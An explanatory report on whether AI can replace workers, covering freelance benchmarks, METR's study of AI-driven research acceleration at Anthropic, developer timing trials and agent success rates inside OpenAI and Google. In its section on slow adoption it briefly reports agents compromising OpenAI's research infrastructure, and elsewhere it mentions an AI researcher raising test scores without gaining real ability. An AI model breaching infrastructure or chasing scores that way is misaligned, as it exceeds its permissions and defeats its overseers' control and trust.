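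The rise doesn't prove the other side right either. That side predicted that the gap would close without special training for each kind of work, and the companies don't disclose what they trained on. Although 230 of the 240 projects are private, a company could still build thousands of practice tasks in the same design programs. ARC Prize's secret games leave the same doubt. The secrecy also makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, part of its collection of benchmark reviews, is labeled "Not enough info".

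The odds of success on Zapier's AutomationBench rose about elevenfold between April and November 2026. On the Remote Labor Index they rose about sevenfold over a similar length of time, from October 2025 to mid-2026. AutomationBench scores should have risen much faster than that by comparison if, as Patel argues, progress depends mainly on practice with replayable tasks. The test runs in a simulated company, a program does the scoring, and Zapier explains how developers can use it as a training environment. However, the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index also benefited from the new agent software, which can be introduced only once.

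Another sevenfold increase in the odds would take the Remote Labor Index from 15.8% to about 58%, and a third such increase would take it above 90%. These figures illustrate the pace but aren't forecasts, because the remaining projects may be harder than the ones models have passed. A better sign of general ability would be success spreading evenly across the trades. If the next hundred projects that models pass are nearly all documents, audio and websites, while architecture and animation stay near zero, companies are probably adding skills one at a time.

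At a low pass rate, trying the AI first can also cost more than hiring a freelancer from the start. Suppose a client has an AI attempt the average $632.60 project, spends the full $150 budget, and hires a freelancer whenever the AI fails. At a 15.8% pass rate, the expected cost is $150 + 0.842 × $632.60, or about $683. To break even, the AI would have to pass 24% of the time, or 75% of the time on a median project costing $200. Many attempts probably cost less than the full budget, and prices are falling, but the calculation leaves out the client's time and the need for someone who knows the trade to check the work, such as whether a 3D model includes the bathroom.

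## Evidence from AI research done with AI

A model that fails more than four out of five freelance projects might still be good at AI research. If so, the limits of reasoning training matter less, because models trained this way could help find whatever the method lacks, such as a way to learn on the job. In a strong version of this argument, which Patel heard from optimists, companies only have to build a superhuman AI researcher. A weaker version requires only models that make human researchers much faster.

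In that case, the method would have needed a further invention, as the critics say, but AI might still replace workers about as soon as the optimists expect.

### Three premises and the doubts about them

The argument depends on three assumptions: that reasoning training works well for at least part of AI research, that speeding up that part speeds up the whole, and that faster research would lead to the ability AI still lacks.

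There is a good case for the first assumption. Much AI research consists of writing code, running it and checking a number such as the loss or the training time. An agent can copy the code and try again, so many of the tasks are replayable. The main doubt is about research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth the effort. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers it unclear whether today's training methods could give models this ability. Anthropic adds that this may not matter much, since paradigm shifts like the transformer come years apart and most progress in between is incremental work that Claude handles well. That is reassuring if many small improvements can produce the missing ability, but if LeCun or Sutton is right, it will take one of the rare paradigm shifts.

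Slow experiments are the main reason to doubt that faster coding speeds up the rest of AI research. A model can write a training program in minutes, but the run may take weeks and use chips that other researchers want. Small trials are quicker but can mislead. Khatri and colleagues found that some training methods that looked better with little compute levelled off at lower performance when given more.

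*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 or 1.2. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of researchers' work, and better algorithms also require compute for experiments. Algorithms also account for only perhaps 60% or 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

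The third assumption is the least secure, because some research results are hard to judge. A training program's speed is easy to measure, but a method for learning on the job has to be tested over months of work. Agents have also misread their own experiments. At Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra mistook the effects of a small token budget for a discovery. An AI researcher that pursued higher scores on existing tests could raise them quickly without getting closer to an ability those tests don't measure.

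### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up research at an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees on the project, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

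The investigators interviewed about 15 staff. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data they saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR's main public measurement compares how fast Anthropic's models improved on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

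METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which fits Kaplan's claim that better algorithms drove most recent progress. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, says METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, which may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The timing fits the idea that Claude's help was the cause, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

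METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI would have multiplied that pace by about 1.6. METR stresses that the 80% is very uncertain, so these results are too.

Most of the benefit came from AI helping people. METR found no highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized the finding by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This may be changing. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's own figures show Claude doing almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026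 and about a quarter by August, with people still supervising.

METR's study therefore supports the weaker version of the argument, in which models speed up human researchers. METR also looked for shortages of compute, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months and found no significant ones. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

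### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with the full evidence, the investigators disagreed about how to interpret it.

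The result at least contradicted what the investigators expected. METR explains that a large acceleration would normally be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends partly on compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said after reading the report that he had been seriously wrong.

The published estimate depends on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different methods of analysis. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's earlier report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's published estimate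 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different argument. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the line is less steep. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion and are only the part of its evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. That is a fair defence of METR, but outsiders can examine only the evidence that Ord disputes.

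Anthropic has since accepted much of the conclusion. It had set a warning threshold of two years' progress in one year, and in August it reported that it had not reached that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already done so. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and the company's latest filing for its stock-market listing says it has now crossed the threshold. The filing bases this partly on what Anthropic expects from its next models, not only on measurement. Anthropic also has a reason to advertise fast progress because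 it is about to sell shares, although its August report erred by understating that progress.

The largest uncertainty is still that the index mostly covers checkable tasks, which may exaggerate the acceleration. But METR also says the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where models' test scores haven't risen much faster but AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

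A model could therefore be improving faster in mathematics than the index shows, and more slowly in work that depends on knowing a client. If the method has a ceiling on uncheckable work, doubling the rate of progress on checkable work might only bring Anthropic to that ceiling sooner. But researchers can sometimes raise a ceiling by changing the training method, as Khatri and colleagues did, and agents that test many such changes could help them.

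### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found for the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal Slack polls in which users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Staff using Mythos 5 had reported half that figure a few months earlier.

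METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered with little effort, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. To see how much difference the second point could make, suppose algorithms account for 70% of progress and their rate of improvement grows with the square root of researchers' productivity, because compute for experiments stays limited. If everyone became 12 times as productive, overall progress would speed up by

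$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \sqrt{12} = 2.7$$

times. A 1.6-fold speed-up would require staff to be only about 3.4 times as productive. These assumptions are simple and the polls are more recent than most of the work behind the index scores, so the two figures needn't match. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals could plausibly shrink to a small multiple for the company even if every employee had answered accurately.

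Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives reason to doubt an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. If the claim were true, Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

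Counting code is a way to measure productivity without self-reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, which METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) gives as 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Kwa nevertheless argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output.

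In one such model, research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code if everything else stays the same, so eight times the code would give $8^{1/3} = 2$ times the output. The calculation fails if agents write longer programs than people would, or if the extra code is for minor projects that nobody would have paid an engineer to do. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

Outside Anthropic, people report smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave median estimates that AI tools made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference may be partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have considered not worth doing. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been in METR's earlier experiment.

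### What happened when METR timed developers

METR's 2025 trial compared developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed with measured times. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had known for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

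That result is out of date as a measurement of AI tools, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, especially from people who enjoy using the tools.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
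|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both confidence intervals in the second trial include zero effect. The true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take a person 20. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made the trial less attractive to developers who would lose the most time by working without AI.

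Time had also become difficult to measure. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so it was unclear how many hours each task had taken. METR concluded that AI had probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. It decided to change the study's design.

### Two models on the same task

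In November 2026, METR tried a design in which no one had to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had up to eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model.

People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times from a model released about four months later. The trial measured results by the program's running time, so they don't depend on anyone's impressions, and participants couldn't keep the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial.

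The pilot doesn't measure how much faster Fable 5 made people than they would have been without AI. If Opus 4.6 already helped, the total gain was larger than the one measured. A gain on one task also can't be generalized to research as a whole, especially because this task is one of the best suited to an agent. All the code is there, every attempt produces a time, and little is lost when an attempt fails. METR presents the pilot as an unpolished research note, and it is mainly useful as a method that METR could repeat with harder tasks.

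METR's expenditure horizon compares agents working alone with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model faster. Agents tend to do well with small budgets, but people make better use of large ones. METR put the break-even budget for the best agent at $3,300, which would buy 22 hours of a person's time at $150 an hour if all of it went on wages.

The best agent in that comparison was therefore worth using alone for work that would take a human researcher a few days on a very well-defined problem. For a larger project, a person was still the better choice. This fits METR's finding at Anthropic that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people. The comparison is also a more demanding test than a time horizon, because an agent has to keep finding improvements after the easy ones run out.

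### Why AI research is a favourable case

An AI company has almost every advantage when it tries to automate its own work. Its staff understand the models' weaknesses and can recognize a bad result. They also have early access to the strongest models, and staff at Anthropic had models that nobody outside the company could use. When an agent fails at a task, the people who notice may be able to build a training environment for it. Douglas remarked that models would learn to do taxes if someone at an AI company cared enough to train them for it. This applies far more strongly to the research that those companies do every day.

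A law firm or a hospital has few of these advantages. Many of its tasks have no quick measure of success, and its staff can't retrain the model when the model makes a mistake. Even in AI research, the gains shrink when a task depends on unwritten knowledge or on judging what is worth saying. Hong found that no model met the standard for employees at Epoch AI, an organization that studies AI. A doubled rate of progress at Anthropic therefore doesn't imply that AI will soon double output at other workplaces, let alone that it can take over their jobs.

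Faster AI research could still bring forward the invention that those jobs may require, a way for AI to learn on the job. The commenter on Patel's essay, who put this 5 to 15 years away at the normal pace, assumed research would become five times faster. If research were only twice as fast, the wait would be 2.5 to 7.5 years, and if it were 1.6 times as fast, about 3 to 9 years. These estimates assume that AI helps the search for a new learning method as much as it raises scores on checkable tasks, but there is no direct evidence of this. They also assume a constant speed-up, although better models should increase it, and METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

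## Records of use inside companies and employment figures

OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often agents succeed at the tasks their own staff give them. These records cover work that people needed done, including vague requests, rather than tasks chosen because a program could score them. Both companies also have strong reasons to make agents work, so their failures are more informative than those of a firm that has barely tried.

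### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's first figures, released on 6 September 2026, covered the use of coding agents across its research organization, which includes infrastructure engineers and managers as well as researchers. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and had an AI agent judge whether each attempt succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Tasks completed with human help could count as successes, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

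OpenAI's second report, dated 18 November according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, this share doubled to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate.

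Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI gives three of these rates, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the report, adds the other two:

| Task | Completed by agents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
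| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

The 29% figure is relevant to the supply of training environments. Greenblatt's 2025 guess that models needed about three more years to do this work reliably looks more reasonable if agents at OpenAI still fail at most such tasks when working alone.

The researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this would imply that 60 people with agents do at least as much as 100 without, making each person about 1.7 times as productive. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Both questions were hypothetical and concerned AI that assists researchers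 rather than replacing them.

By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all day and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

People still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae reports that researchers working on text prediction credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff still thought they were better than agents at choosing research directions, though one had no confidence that this would last.

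### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that these records contradict the benchmark trends. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Predictions that combine Epoch AI's index with METR's time horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his estimates. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, overestimated the length of real tasks that agents can complete by a factor of more than 100.

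Naam adds that the gap is growing. From June to October, the length of tasks AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI rose far more slowly than in either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart.

OpenAI's two published success rates for each month allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The last two rows of this table come from drawing METR's type of curve through the first two, treating the tasks as typically 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

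| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures fit Naam's account, but they require extending the curve to tasks at most a tenth as long as those it is based on. The 50% figures need much less extrapolation and imply a doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend. OpenAI's data are therefore much clearer evidence against the level of the benchmark predictions than against their pace.

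As with METR's tasks, a few kinds of work at which agents often fail, such as code for serving models, can keep the 80% figure low no matter how much agents improve at monitoring. Requests that are impossible or too vague to fulfil have a similar effect. If they make up 10% of all requests, an agent must succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and on the October curve this would cut the 16 minutes to about six. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for broken tools, but the right correction is uncertain.

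The benchmark side of his comparison is also uncertain because the nine hours is an extrapolation. METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, was four hours, or 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Part of the remaining difference may arise because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast, so if OpenAI's estimates assume somebody who already knows the code, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. But OpenAI hasn't calibrated its estimates against METR's, so the full tenfold correction may not apply.

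The standards of success differ too. METR writes tasks that can be scored by a rule, while OpenAI uses an AI model to judge from a session whether the researcher got what they wanted. OpenAI's standard is closer to an employer's, but the model may misjudge some sessions, and leaving out uncertain outcomes could raise or lower the success rate.

The trend in success rates is hard to interpret because researchers may change which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 50 of 100 routine tasks in spring. By autumn they can do 80 of those tasks, but researchers have also begun to delegate 100 harder ones, of which the agents complete 20. The overall success rate is still 50%, even though the agents have improved. Researchers could also learn which requests work and stop making the others, which would raise the rate without any improvement in the model. OpenAI's September report describes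 a shift towards higher-level and longer tasks, so the first effect is plausible, but the success rates don't show which effect was larger.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't show that an employer can safely hand over work of that length. His evidence for a slowdown is weaker. To test for a slowdown, OpenAI would have to give successive models the same real requests and judge the results by the same standard.

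Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for Google's October model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also finds that agents are taking over some parts of the work while people remain involved.

Google's engineers use the model on very large projects. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* reports that agents are helping to translate programs into the programming language Rust, including an operating-system kernel of more than 800,000 lines. A translation is unusually easy to check because the new program should behave like the old one, which helps explain how agents can contribute to such large projects despite a limit of nine minutes. Google also has people and automated tools audit the code before it goes into use.

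### Jobs, layoffs and first jobs

National employment figures cover far more occupations than the companies' records, but they are less direct evidence of what AI can do. The payroll company ADP and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab track millions of American workers in more than 700 occupations. According to HRMorning's *AI Transformation Is Reason to Rethink How You Measure Performance*, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew 0.1% in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed.

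Even that modest difference may have other causes. The most exposed occupations are largely office jobs, and interest rates or earlier over-hiring can affect them differently from nursing or construction.

Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI can also overstate or understate how many jobs are lost to it. An executive may blame AI for cuts caused by falling sales because that makes the company look modern. A company that stops replacing people who leave may lose just as many jobs to AI without announcing any layoffs.

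In April 2026, *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* in The Indian Express found only anecdotal evidence of AI destroying jobs outside the technology industry, but said entry-level programmers had reason to worry. HRMorning reports that employment trends differ between early-career and experienced workers, but gives no figures.

Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. The publication concluded that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce.

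A fall in junior hiring would be serious for young workers, but it wouldn't show that AI can do a worker's whole job. Employers often give beginners short, well-defined tasks that someone senior will check, and agents do best at those tasks. If agents took over a quarter of the work of a team of eight, the team might manage with six people, even though the agents hadn't done all of anyone's job. The two lost jobs would probably be junior ones.

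A system that could do a whole job might leave employment unchanged for years if companies adopted it slowly, or if lower prices led customers to buy more of the work. Employment figures can therefore be the same whether companies use a weak system widely or a strong one hardly at all.

### How much slow adoption can explain

There is good evidence that companies leave much of the available technology unused. OpenAI sells plugins that connect an agent to a company's data and tools. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 95% of active users at OpenAI itself use them each week, compared with 21% at its leading customers and 9% at typical ones. OpenAI's staff have unusual jobs and easy access to experts, so other firms need not reach 95%. But leading and typical customers can buy the same product, and the rate at leading customers is still more than twice as high.

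OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) goes further and says that organizations are now constrained mainly by their own readiness rather than by the models. OpenAI sells the models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

Capable systems face obstacles unrelated to their skill at a task. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article about METR's result for Mythos Preview, argues that a new autonomy record won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. A hospital that accepts an AI's diagnosis still needs someone who is liable if the diagnosis is wrong, and a patient may want to hear it from a person.

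Security problems can stop even a company that is eager to use AI agents. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service in which it trained models after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It brought the service back with much tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. A bank would be sensible to keep similar agents away from its payment systems, however good they were at the work.

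These obstacles weaken Patel's comparison with hiring, since AI agents, unlike new employees, can be deployed as thousands of identical copies with the same security flaw. But slow adoption can't explain why agents working alone inside OpenAI still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* reports that about 98% of the staff use Codex, up from roughly 40% in August 2025. Legal, finance and recruiting had made it their main AI tool by around April 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices.

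The Next Web rightly notes that all the adoption figures come from the company that sells Codex. The failure rates also come from that company, but it has little reason to exaggerate how often its product fails.

Revenue figures are even weaker evidence. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) cites a table in an August OpenAI report that showed no statistically significant link between revenue per employee and how much those employees used AI. The work AI speeds up may add little to sales, or the gains may take longer to appear. Comparing companies can't separate these explanations, because an oil company earns more per employee than a software consultancy regardless of how either uses AI.

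### A whole role, for several months

A record that could show which of the two views is right would follow a whole role instead of a collection of tasks. For example, an employer would give an AI agent all the work of an accounts clerk, including odd requests outside the job description. It would record errors and their cost, the time people spent supervising and correcting the agent, and the results over at least six months. It would need the same figures for human clerks in comparable offices, because people make mistakes and need supervision too.

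Supervision time would be especially informative. If a full-time role takes 160 hours a month and somebody spends 40 of those hours checking the agent, the employer saves three quarters of a job but still needs a person who can do it. The record should also show when supervision time falls. If it falls from 40 hours to 5 while the model's weights stay the same, that would suggest the model can learn enough from notes and files to do the job. If it falls only when a new model arrives, the improvement comes from the AI company's training, and the employer has to wait for the next release for more.

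The closest case in OpenAI's reports is internal technical support. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents. One team stopped holding sessions and moved on to improving other systems. Posts in one of the main support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions.

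This is only one of those teams' duties, and OpenAI hasn't published how much time researchers lose to bad advice. In its November figures, agents succeeded at answering technical questions 72% of the time, so more than a quarter of the answers may not have solved the problem. The teams' own success rate is unknown. Because an agent is available at any hour, it may be worth consulting first even if it is wrong more often than a colleague, as long as someone who knows the system is still there when the agent fails.
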